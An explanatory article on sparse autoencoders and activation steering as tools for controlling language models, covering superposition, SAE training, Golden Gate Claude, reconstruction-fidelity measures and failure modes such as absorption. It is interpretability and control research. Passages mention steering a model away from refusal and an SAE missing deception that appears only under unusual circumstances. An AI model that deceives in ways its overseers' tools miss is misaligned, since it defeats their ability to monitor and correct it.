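# Limits of sparse autoencoders and activation steering as ways to control language models

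## What are sparse autoencoders and activation steering, and how can they be used to control a model?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that reconstructs a larger network's internal activity from a long list of parts, using only a few at a time. Activation steering means changing a language model's internal activity while it runs, in order to change what it writes. Both techniques come from interpretability research, which tries to work out how neural networks produce their outputs, and both have since drawn interest as ways to control language models. If flattery or deception corresponds to something identifiable inside a model, an operator could turn it down there without retraining the model or relying on the model to follow an instruction. How well this works depends on how accurately an SAE describes the activity in question, and on what else changes when someone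 edits that activity.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector a layer computes for one token is called an *activation*. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) mainly studied small models whose activations had 512 or 1,024 entries. Larger models have longer activations.

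Almost all current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Each block adds its output to the vector it receives, and the running sum for each token is called the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token, picks one, and repeats the process. Because each block adds to this running sum, an edit to the residual stream at one layer reaches every later layer, which is why steering is usually applied to the residual stream. SAEs are often trained on it too, although He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, also trained them on the attention and MLP outputs of Qwen3, a family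 of open models from Alibaba.

The individual entries of the residual stream mean little on their own. Applying a random linear transformation to the whole space, then undoing it in the weights that follow, would change the entries completely but leave the model's behavior the same. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions, which are fixed patterns across all the entries. An activation can extend a long way along a direction or hardly at all. The classic example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". A *feature* is a property that the model represents, such as "this text is in French", and the linear representation hypothesis is the claim that each feature has its own direction.

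### Superposition

A space with n dimensions has at most n directions at right angles to one another, so a model that kept its features perfectly separate could represent at most n of them. Modeling language seems to require far more. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent more than n features by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is possible because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n.

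In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the first clear demonstration that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. They trained tiny networks to compress five synthetic features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them, and they varied how often each feature appeared. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Sharing dimensions causes *interference*, meaning that an active feature also registers faintly along its neighbours' directions. But rare features are seldom active together, and a simple nonlinear step can filter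 out small amounts of noise.

The smallest case of superposition is two features that share a single number, one pushing it up and the other pushing it down. A ReLU is a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Applying it to the number recovers the first feature, and applying it to the number with its sign flipped recovers the second. Errors occur only when both features are active, so they become less common as the features become rarer. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), a linear readout can recover at most half of each feature's variance. Their definition of superposition therefore requires that the feature directions overlap and that a single decoder of a stated type can still recover each feature to a stated accuracy.

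All of this is well established for toy networks, but for large language models it is a working assumption with some support. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) relied on it to build the best-known SAEs in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, but acknowledged that the theory "isn't that tested".

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If an activation is a sum of a few feature directions out of a very large stock, then recovering the features means finding the stock. Nobody knows the directions in advance. An SAE estimates them from examples, by learning to squeeze each activation into a sparse code and back. Write x for the activation. The encoder computes one number for each entry i in a dictionary much larger than x:

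fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The decoder then adds up the dictionary's directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its number, plus a constant vector b:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each dictionary entry is a *latent*, with fᵢ as its activation strength and dᵢ as its decoder direction. Papers often call latents "features", which blurs a distinction that matters for control: a latent is the SAE's estimate of a feature, and the estimate can be wrong. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small:

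loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The squared-error term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The other term, an L1 penalty, grows with the total strength of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero. λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for sparsity. Training could also shrink the L1 penalty without making the latents sparser, by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long. Cunningham and colleagues prevented this by fixing every direction's length at one, while Templeton and colleagues multiplied each latent's strength in the penalty by the length of its direction.

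An example with three dimensions and four latents can show the whole procedure. Let x = (4, 3, 0.5), and assume that every direction has length one, the constant b is zero, and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder. Four directions cannot all be at right angles to one another in three dimensions, so latent 4 overlaps with latents 1 and 3. The encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction, which for latent 4 is −0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = −2.

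| | Direction | Reading of x | Strength with L1 penalty (λ = 2) | Strength with no penalty, two largest kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Latent 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Latent 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Latent 4 | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Rebuilt vector | | | (3, 2, 0) | (4, 3, 0) |
| Error left over | | | (1, 1, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) |

In the column with the penalty, each encoder bias is −1, so the readings become 3, 2, −0.5 and −3, and the ReLU leaves two latents active. The rebuilt vector is 3d₁ + 2d₂ = (3, 2, 0). The *reconstruction error* is (1, 1, 0.5), and its squared length is about 9% of that of x. Setting latents 1, 2 and 3 to 4, 3 and 0.5 would rebuild x exactly, but the loss would be 2 × 7.5 = 15, against 2.25 + 2 × 5 = 12.25 for the inexact copy. Minimizing the loss therefore favors the inexact copy, which drops the weak component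 and also understates the two strong ones, a bias known as shrinkage. Templeton and colleagues used this kind of SAE and believed that shrinkage significantly harmed its performance.

SAE designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity:

- A ReLU SAE zeroes negative readings and relies on the L1 penalty during training to push most readings below zero.
- A TopK SAE keeps the k largest readings for each token, zeroes the rest, and needs no penalty.
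- A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own learned threshold, leaves readings above it untouched and zeroes the others, with a training penalty on the number of active latents.

The last column of the table shows TopK with k = 2, and a JumpReLU with every threshold at 1 would give the same answer. The only error here is the omitted weak component, about 1% of the squared length. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reported that TopK SAEs were more accurate than ReLU SAEs at equal sparsity, and that the gap widened with scale. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), an analysis of reasoning in language models, used TopK to avoid shrinkage. JumpReLU lets the number of active latents vary from token to token. He and colleagues chose it for Qwen3 because earlier work had found it slightly better than TopK and it had performed well in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the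 Gemma 2 models. Even without shrinkage, real SAEs of every type leave some of each activation unexplained.

Sparse autoencoders are trained without labels, so researchers label the latents afterwards by looking at the text on which each one is active. Cunningham and colleagues automated this with a method from earlier work. They prompt a language model to describe what the text samples have in common, then prompt it again to predict the latent's strength on new text from that description alone. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. The labels for the first five latents in one of their dictionaries scored between −0.11 and 0.57. Labels such as "legal terms and court case references" (0.19) are therefore hypotheses about latents, and some are weak.

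### How steering works

Steering does not need an SAE. The common recipe starts from contrasting prompts. Suppose that the behaviour is refusal. An experimenter collects some requests that the model refuses and similar ones that it answers, runs both sets through the model, and records the activation at one layer, perhaps at the last token of each prompt. The *steering vector* is the difference between the two averages:

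v = (mean activation on refused requests) − (mean activation on answered requests)

As the model generates text, the software replaces each activation x at that layer with x + αv. The coefficient α sets how strongly the model is steered, and a negative α pushes it away from refusing. The weights don't change, so setting α to zero restores the original model. Choosing the prompts takes care because any other difference between the two sets, such as topic or length, also ends up in v.

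An SAE provides a set of ready-made directions, so the experimenter can pick a latent and add αdᵢ instead of αv. The search for a suitable latent can start from a single example. To find refusal latents in Qwen3, He and colleagues wrote one harmful request and a refusal in reply, passed the activations for the reply's tokens through the SAE, and looked for latents that were active often and strongly.

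SAEs also allow *clamping*, which sets a latent to a chosen value c regardless of its previous value. Templeton and colleagues split each activation into the SAE's rebuilt version and the error, changed one latent in the rebuilt version, and added the error back unchanged. The result is x + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ. In the TopK version of the example, clamping latent 1 to 10 changes the rebuilt vector from (4, 3, 0) to (10, 3, 0), and restoring the error gives (10, 3, 0.5). Without restoring the error, the edit would also delete the 0.5, and the model would lose whatever it was using that component for. Adding 6d₁ would have had the same effect on this token, but on a token where latent 1 was zero, it would raise the latent to 6, while clamping would set it to 10.

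Even in this tiny model, the latents overlap, so steering one can unintentionally change the readings along others. Clamping latent 4 to 5 turns x into (1, 3, 4.5), which lowers the reading along latent 1 from 4 to 1 and raises the reading along latent 3 from 0.5 to 4.5.

### Golden Gate Claude

In the best-known demonstration, from May 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. The SAEs had roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and on average fewer than 300 in each were active on a given token. One latent in the largest SAE was most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to them in several languages and in pictures, although the SAE was trained only on text, and it was weakly active on similar bridges and other monuments.

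When the team clamped this latent to ten times its highest observed value at every token, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Other latents had equally specific effects. Clamping a latent for code errors to three times its maximum made the model report an error in a correct program. Clamping it to minus five times its maximum made the model give the output that a faulty program would have produced without the error.

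The team found that interesting results usually required steering strengths well outside the latent's natural range. They suspected that related latents normally rise together, so moving one alone takes more force. At around a hundred times the latent's maximum activation, the model typically produced nonsense, such as repeating one token forever.

Anthropic put the steered model online for 24 hours. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and when asked for a love story, it wrote about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, called the edit "a precise, surgical change". That description fits the edit itself, which changed one latent out of 34 million, but it fits the effect less well, since by Anthropic's own account the model brought up the bridge in reply to most queries,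 relevant or not. The experiment achieved its aim of showing that a latent can *cause* behaviour that matches its label, but it left open whether the same method can change one behaviour without affecting the rest.

### Reading, writing and controls outside the model

A direction in activation space can be used to detect a property or to change the model's output. A *probe* is a small classifier that uses activations to detect whether a property is present, such as whether a request concerns weapons, without changing the model. Steering alters the activations, which changes the output. Researchers can use SAE latents for both purposes, by reading a latent's strength to detect a property or clamping it to steer the model.

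Being able to read a property from a model's activations does not guarantee that changing those activations will control the model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature on a six-level scale and put a successful probe near the bottom, because a property can be readable from the activations even if the model doesn't use it. A claim near the top requires an intervention and a measured change in behaviour. Templeton and colleagues made the same point about their own latents, noting that one could respond consistently to something and still have no function.

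Unlike probes and steering, *proxy-level controls* don't need access to the model's activations. They sit in the software that carries every request and response between the user and the model, and they include added instructions, text filters, limits on which tools the model may use, and logging. "Proxy" here means a server that relays traffic, as in networking, not a proxy metric or a smaller model that stands in for a larger one. The literature more often calls these controls guardrails, external guards or gateways.

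Activation steering edits a model's activations directly, whereas adding an instruction changes them only through the input text. Anthropic distinguished the clamped latent in Golden Gate Claude from a system prompt (a standing instruction attached to every input) that tells the model to pretend to be a bridge. It also distinguished the clamped latent from fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights through further training.

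These methods control a model only if they produce the intended change and leave nearly everything else alone, and the operator can check both. Steering experiments often test only the intended change. In the Qwen3 case study, He and colleagues wanted the steered model to refuse every request, including harmless ones, and counted a response as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". That is a reasonable test of whether a latent influences refusal. But an operator who wants a model to refuse dangerous requests also needs it to keep answering harmless ones as accurately as before, and counting stock phrases would not detect a failure to do so.

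## How much of a model's activations do sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct?

How much an SAE fails to reconstruct depends on the measure. In 2024 OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on the residual stream of GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the model. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reported that when the SAE's reconstructions replaced the real activations at that layer, GPT-4 kept 98.2% of its predictive ability on the usual scale, but predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. These results differ so much because they use different baselines.

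### Error in the activations

The simplest measure, mean squared error (MSE), averages the squared length of the reconstruction error over many tokens:

MSE = mean of ‖x − x̂‖²

An MSE means little without knowing how long the activations are. As Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, pointed out, activation lengths can differ by orders of magnitude between parts of a model, so the same MSE could be excellent at one layer and terrible at another. Researchers therefore usually divide it by the error of a trivial reconstruction that ignores the input and always returns the average activation x̄. The result is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

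FVU = mean of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ mean of ‖x − x̄‖²

explained variance = 1 − FVU

Explained variance is calculated from squared lengths, which makes errors look small. When explained variance is 0.85, 15% of the variance is unexplained, and the error vector is typically about 39% as long as the centred activation, x − x̄, because √0.15 ≈ 0.39. Reducing the error to 10% of the centred activation's length would require an explained variance of 0.99.

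A rule of thumb such as "10–40% error" is also too vague to use, because it doesn't specify how error is measured. The SAE in the example has a 15% error by variance and a 39% error by length, so it falls near either end of the range depending on the measure. The papers on the GPT-4, Gemma and Qwen SAEs report fidelity for particular layers, dictionary sizes and sparsities, so they don't support a general range either.

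Leaving out the centring makes the error look even smaller. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a page of statistics on one Gemma Scope SAE, lists a length of 149 for the activations, 138 for the reconstructions, and a "relative reconstruction bias" of 1.00. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) introduced this bias measure to detect shrinkage. A value below 1 means that scaling the reconstructions up would reduce the error, and at exactly 1 no rescaling helps. When the value is 1, the error is on average at right angles to the reconstruction, so Pythagoras's theorem gives its approximate length as √(149² − 138²) ≈ 56. The reconstruction is therefore about 92% as long as the activation, but the error is still about 38% as long as the activation, or 14% of its squared length. The unexplained share of the *variance*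 must be higher than 14%, because subtracting the average activation shrinks the denominator without changing the error.

Even with careful centring, explained variance counts variance in every direction equally, whether or not the model uses that direction. Suppose an activation has two independent components, one with a variance of 99 that later layers don't use and one with a variance of 1 that determines whether the model refuses a request. An SAE that reconstructs only the larger component explains 99% of the variance but omits the one that controls refusal.

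Reconstruction error also varies with a token's position in the text, which an average doesn't show. In a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that the error in reconstructing the residual stream was close to zero for the first few tokens, then rose, quickly at first and then more slowly. They evaluated their SAEs on sequences of 1,024 tokens, whereas *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* used contexts of 64 tokens. If GPT-4's activations follow the same pattern, the shorter contexts make its SAE look more accurate than it would be on long conversations.

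### Damage to the predictions

The alternative is to splice the SAE into the model. The software replaces each activation at one layer with its reconstruction, the later layers continue from there, and the experimenter checks how much worse the predictions become. The standard score is cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Its unit is the nat. The damage is the added cross-entropy, often called delta loss:

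added cross-entropy = loss with the SAE spliced in − original loss

If the original loss is 2.5 nats and the loss with the SAE spliced in is 2.7, the SAE has added 0.2 nats. The spliced model then gives the correct token about 18% less probability on geometric average, since e^−0.2 is about 0.82. That is a large increase in loss for a language model, because late in pretraining developers have to multiply the compute to reduce the loss by that much.

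Papers often convert the added cross-entropy into a percentage by comparing it with the damage from setting the activations to zero. This is *loss recovered*:

loss recovered = 1 − (spliced loss − original loss) ÷ (zeroed loss − original loss)

If zeroing the activations raises the loss from 2.5 to 12.0, the SAE in the example recovers 1 − 0.2 ÷ 9.5 = 97.9%. The percentage is high mainly because zeroing the residual stream does severe damage by deleting everything the earlier layers have computed. Zeroing the output of a single MLP does much less harm, because the rest of the residual stream remains intact. If that raised the loss by only 0.5 nats, an SAE that added the same 0.2 nats would recover 60%. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* made this objection to the measure and put the 98.2% for GPT-4 in a footnote. On the example's baseline of 9.5 nats, the missing 1.8% would be about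 0.17 nats.

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the token that came next, so it misses changes among the alternatives. Suppose that the original model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and two other tokens 0.4 and 0.1, and that splicing in the SAE swaps the last two. The added cross-entropy for this token is zero, although the model is now four times as likely to write one of the wrong tokens. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence picks up the change, because it compares the whole distribution before splicing, p, with the distribution afterwards, q:

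KL = sum over all tokens t of p(t) × ln(p(t) ÷ q(t))

In this case the KL divergence is 0.4 ln 4 − 0.1 ln 4, or about 0.42 nats. Unlike added cross-entropy, KL divergence is never negative, so an improvement on one token cannot cancel damage on another. That makes it the better measure for control, where an operator wants everything except the target behaviour to stay the same. But it is still an average over ordinary text, so an SAE could ruin the model's handling of one request in ten thousand and hardly change the score.

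The compute comparison estimates how much pretraining compute would produce a model with the same loss as the spliced model. For GPT-4, the estimate was 10% of the original amount. The comparison makes small differences in loss easier to interpret, but it requires a curve relating compute to loss for the model family, which outside researchers seldom have. It also doesn't mean that the spliced GPT-4 behaves like a smaller GPT-4, because two models with the same average loss can fail on different things.

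### What published SAEs achieve

SAEs released since the GPT-4 result mostly cover smaller open models. Gemma Scope contains more than 400 SAEs on Gemma 2, counting those that differ only in sparsity as one, and training them took over 20% of the compute used for GPT-3. Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In 2026, He and colleagues released a suite of SAEs for Qwen3. These papers plot fidelity as curves instead of giving one number per SAE, so the table lists their main results in words.

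| SAE | Place in the model | Latents | Active per token | Reported fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* | Residual stream, 5/6 of the way through | 16 million | – | 98.2% loss recovered; loss matches 10% of pretraining compute |
| Gemma 2 2B, Neuronpedia | Residual stream, layer 12 of 26 | 16,000 | 80 | Reconstruction 0.92 times as long as the activation |
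| Gemma 3 1B, McDougall and colleagues | Residual stream, four depths | 16,000 to 1 million | 10 to 150 | Error falls with more latents and with more active ones |
| Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues | Residual stream, MLP and attention outputs, every layer | 16,000 or 65,000 | 80 or 160 | Added loss falls with more active latents; explained variance hardly changes |

In the Qwen3 suite, raising the number of active latents from 80 to 160 barely changed explained variance but generally reduced the damage to the model's predictions. The extra latents evidently captured components that account for little variance but help the model's predictions.

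An SAE can explain more of the variance in a model's activations than another SAE does and still do more damage to the model's predictions. In Qwen3-4B, SAEs on the MLP outputs of the middle layers had notably low explained variance, while those on the attention outputs scored high. But when He and colleagues replaced the activations with the SAEs' reconstructions, the SAEs on MLP outputs generally preserved the model's predictions better.

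Lieberum and colleagues saw a similar mismatch in Gemma 2. FVU was about the same for the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs, but SAEs on the residual stream consistently increased the model's loss more. They suggest that this is because each MLP or attention block contributes only a small part of the residual stream, so even a large relative error in one block's output is small compared with the total, while the same relative error in the residual stream applies to the whole total. McDougall and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 3. In both families, a given percentage of error therefore increases loss most in the residual stream, which is where steering is usually applied.

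SAEs on attention outputs did less damage than SAEs on the residual stream in the Gemma suite, but more in the Qwen3 suite. The Gemma SAEs reconstruct the attention output before the attention block's final linear transformation, whereas the Qwen3 SAEs reconstruct it after. The models and training texts also differ, so the opposite results may not be due to attention itself.

How much SAEs lose also depends on the layer. In Qwen3-1.7B, SAEs on the residual stream and MLP outputs preserved most of the model's performance in the first two layers, did markedly worse in layers 2 to 4 (counting from zero), and improved again in later layers. He and colleagues suggested that the early dip reflects a transitional stage in which the model mixes its features more strongly, but they didn't test this.

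Operators deploy chat models, but many SAEs are trained on the base models from which those chat models were fine-tuned. Lieberum and colleagues tested base-model SAEs on responses written by the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The base-model SAEs added almost as little loss as SAEs trained on the chat model, though they compared less well on FVU. The team speculated that fine-tuning adds some chat-specific features that have little effect on next-token prediction. If so, the small difference in loss is less reassuring for control than it seems, because fine-tuning often introduces or strengthens the behaviours that operators want to steer, such as refusal. For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues also fine-tuned the SAEs on the chat models' responses.

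### Sparsity and dictionary size

Letting more latents be active at once or making the dictionary larger can reduce the error, but both have drawbacks. As the number of active latents approaches the number of entries in the activation, reconstruction becomes trivial, and the SAE no longer breaks the activation into a few parts that a person could inspect. If the dictionary were large enough to have one latent for every activation the SAE might receive, the SAE could reconstruct each activation perfectly with a single active latent, without capturing any structure. Reconstruction error is therefore informative only when the sparsity and dictionary size are also stated.

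For SAEs trained on GPT-4 until they stopped improving, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* fitted a formula to this trade-off. With n latents in the dictionary and k active per token, the fraction of variance unexplained is

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

For a fixed k, the first term is a power law in n, so each doubling of the dictionary reduces it by the same percentage. The second term doesn't depend on n, so no dictionary can remove that error at that sparsity. The values in the table are calculated from the fitted formula with its rounded constants, not measured separately. The last row extrapolates far beyond any existing SAE.

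| Latents in the dictionary | Unexplained with 32 active | Unexplained with 256 active |
|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 1 million | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 16.8 million | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.17 |

With 32 active latents, making the dictionary 128 times larger, from 131,000 latents to 16.8 million, removes less than a third of the error. Halving the *reducible* part of the error takes a dictionary about 70 times larger with 32 active latents, or 16 times larger with 256. Even with 16.8 million latents and 256 active, the error vector is about 45% as long as the centred activation.

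The irreducible term surprised the OpenAI team. They suggested that activations might contain some other kind of structure that a sparse sum of directions cannot capture, or unstructured noise, which would be much harder for an SAE to model. Losing noise would not harm control, but losing structure that the model uses would, and the formula can't be used to tell which is being lost.

At a fixed number of active latents, SAEs trained on larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents in total to reach the same MSE, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. Nominal dictionary size can overstate how many latents an SAE uses, because some stop activating, or "die", during training. Only about 12 million latents were live in Templeton and colleagues' 34-million-latent SAE, whereas OpenAI reduced the share of dead latents to 7% in its 16-million-latent SAE.

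Better designs reduce the reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, but they don't eliminate it. Gated SAEs, introduced by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, separate the decision about which latents are active from the estimate of how strong they are, and apply the sparsity penalty only to the decision. They needed about half as many active latents as ReLU SAEs for comparable fidelity. Part of the remaining error comes from the encoder rather than the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, notes that an SAE computes its latents in a single pass, which can give a worse combination than searching for the best one for each activation. The search would reduce the error without adding latents, but it would require more computation for every token.

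Comparing fidelity figures from different papers, or even from different layers in one paper, is unreliable. The variance in the denominator of FVU and the zeroed loss in the denominator of loss recovered both change from layer to layer. Allowing more active latents improves the score even when the method is no better. Scores also depend on the text. The Gemma Scope SAEs, for example, did less damage on mathematics problems than on proceedings of the European Parliament. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommended matching the average sparsity, the data and the way of splicing the SAE into the model before comparing results. They also treated reconstruction, preserved behaviour and recovery of the right features as separate outcomes, so a good score on one doesn't establish the others.

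Google DeepMind (2025) hoped that Gemma Scope 2 would help researchers develop practical defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), hallucinations and sycophancy. But McDougall and colleagues still listed measuring how much SAEs miss, and how much this matters in practice, as an open problem. The first Gemma Scope paper had listed the same problem a year earlier.

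### Why errors of the same size do different damage

The effect of a reconstruction error on a model's output depends on more than the error's size. In 2024 the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee compared replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction and replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original. He reported that the SAE reconstructions disturbed the model's output more.

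Geometry suggests why an SAE's error can do more damage than a random error of the same size. In a space with 1,024 dimensions, a random direction typically overlaps with any given direction by only 1/√1,024, or about 3%. A random error of length 10 therefore changes the reading along any one feature by about 0.3, and most of the directions it affects don't matter on a given token. But if an SAE omits a feature that does matter on that token and has a strength of 10, the error also has length 10 and removes that feature's entire reading.

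The same argument shows that random noise is a weak baseline. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so noise spread evenly over all directions is unlike anything the model normally encounters. A fairer test would draw the random errors from the directions in which activations vary. If the gap shrank under that test, it would mean that SAE errors are damaging because they resemble real changes in the activations, not because SAEs fail in some unusual way. The damage to the model would be the same in either case, so the finding is still a reason not to judge an SAE by MSE.

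MSE is a reasonable guide to progress within one family of SAEs but a poor one for choosing between families. In GPT-2 small, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that TopK SAEs damaged predictions less than other types with the same MSE and number of active latents. For a single design at fixed sparsity, however, MSE and damage followed a clean power law as the dictionary grew.

One response is to train the SAE on the damage directly. End-to-end training splices the SAE into the model during training and penalizes changes in the model's output, so the SAE learns to preserve what later layers use. It costs more than ordinary training, because every update has to pass through the rest of the language model as well. McDougall and colleagues therefore trained their SAEs on MSE first, and then fine-tuned a select few of them briefly with a combined loss:

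loss = (MSE + α × β × KL) ÷ (1 + β), with α = MSE ÷ KL

The factor α puts the MSE and KL terms on the same scale, and β sets how much weight matching the output receives. If MSE is 0.20 and KL is 0.05, then α is 4, and with β = 1 both terms contribute 0.20. Training treats α as a constant when it calculates each update, so at this setting the SAE is trained equally to match the activation and the output. With β = 0, the loss is ordinary MSE.

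Gemma Scope 2 gives the objective but no before-and-after comparison, so it doesn't show how much the fine-tuning improved fidelity. The KL divergence loss measures how well the SAE preserves the model's output on the fine-tuning text, so a behaviour that rarely appears there, such as deception under unusual circumstances, contributes almost nothing to the loss. An SAE could therefore match the model's ordinary predictions very closely and still omit the part of the activation that an operator most wants to control.

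## Does a good reconstruction mean that the right features were found?

An SAE can reconstruct activations well from latents that don't match the model's features. Reconstruction scores measure only how closely the sum of the active latents matches the original activation. A good score doesn't show what an individual latent's direction represents or when that latent is active, and an operator needs to know both to clamp it.

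### What the error contains

OpenAI's scaling formula for SAEs trained on GPT-4 includes an error that no dictionary size removes, and the team couldn't tell whether it was noise or structure. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict SAE errors. They ran public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B on about 247,000 activations and fitted a linear map to predict the SAE's error from the activation. This splits the error into a linearly predictable part and a nonlinear remainder.

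A missing latent produces error that a linear map can predict from the SAE's input, x. If an SAE has no latent for the third direction in a three-dimensional space, its error always includes the third entry of x, which a linear map can read off. If the latent exists but becomes active only above a threshold, the error equals the third entry below the threshold and zero above it, and no linear map can match that exactly.

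The linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the errors, depending on the SAE. In the middle layers, larger dictionaries at the same sparsity had a smaller predictable part of the error, but the remainder stayed about the same size. Engels and colleagues inferred that the features an SAE has yet to learn lie mostly in the predictable part. The remainder also affects the model's predictions, since adding either part back to the reconstruction restored them roughly in proportion to that part's size. If the trend continues, larger dictionaries alone will not recover the remainder.

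Engels and colleagues also cite two follow-ups to Wes Gurnee's comparison that used a fairer baseline, in which the random errors pointed along the difference between two real activations. SAE errors no longer did more damage than the random errors, as one would expect if SAE errors resemble real changes in the activations.

SAEs miss some features because they are rare. Templeton and colleagues looked for latents for particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that an SAE's chance of having one depended predictably on how often the concept occurred. Rare features have little effect on the average loss. If omitting a feature adds 100 to the squared error on each token where it occurs, and it occurs once in a million tokens, learning it would reduce the mean squared error by only 0.0001. Training can reduce the loss more by refining the latents for common features.

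### How latents go wrong when the reconstruction is good

*Absorption* occurs when a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs the general one should detect. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a clear case in a Gemma Scope SAE on layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Latent 6510 appeared to detect tokens that start with "S", and did so fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found, and its maximum is 1). But it was inactive on the token "short". Latent 1085 was active there instead, as it was on other variants of the word.

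The model could still identify "S" as the first letter of "short" because latent 1085, the latent for that word, had absorbed the spelling feature. When the team switched that latent off, the model became much worse at naming the letter. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

Absorption can reduce the training loss even when the reconstruction is already perfect. If s is the "starts with S" direction and w is the rest of what the model represents about "short", both of length one and at right angles, then the activation is s + w. An SAE with a separate latent for each direction needs two active latents, with a total strength of 2. If the "short" latent instead points along s + w and the "starts with S" latent stays off, one latent of strength √2, or about 1.4, produces the same vector. Both solutions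 have zero error, but the second is sparser.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. An SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside another, its latent absorbed the other's direction, but the SAE still recovered the two independent features correctly.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured absorption in language models by finding tokens whose first letter a linear probe identified but the main latents for that letter missed, then checking that a single other latent carried the information. It found absorption in every SAE tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones, so enlarging the dictionary can improve the reconstruction while making the latents less reliable. The paper describes its count as an underestimate because it leaves out cases in which several latents share the absorbed feature. *Tree SAE*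 (2026), which proposes an SAE with a hierarchical structure, still uses the test.

*Splitting* is usually less harmful. A feature that has one latent in a small SAE may have several in a larger one, as when "math" becomes "algebra" and "geometry". One Gemma Scope SAE has separate latents for tokens starting with a capital "L" and a small "l". An operator can use the two together, but will miss part of the feature if they find only one.

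*Hedging* is the opposite problem, in which one latent mixes several features. Suppose an SAE has a latent for feature A but none for feature B, which is present on half of the tokens with A. Both features have strength one, and they point at right angles to each other. If the latent reconstructs only A, the squared error on tokens with A averages 0.5. If it reconstructs A plus half of B, the squared error on those tokens is always 0.25. Mixing the features halves the average error, but the latent no longer represents A alone. In 2025, David Chanin and two co-authors described hedging as a problem of narrow SAEs whose features are correlated. Wide SAEs absorb more, so no size obviously avoids both problems.

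The latents also depend on the random values from which training starts. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported that SAEs trained on the same data with different starting values learn different features. If two SAEs reconstruct the activations equally well, we can't tell from the reconstruction which of them, if either, matches the model. Finding the same latent in several runs is better evidence, but Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that it doesn't validate the latent's meaning. For example, absorption follows from the loss function, so it could recur in every run.

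### How many known features do SAEs recover?

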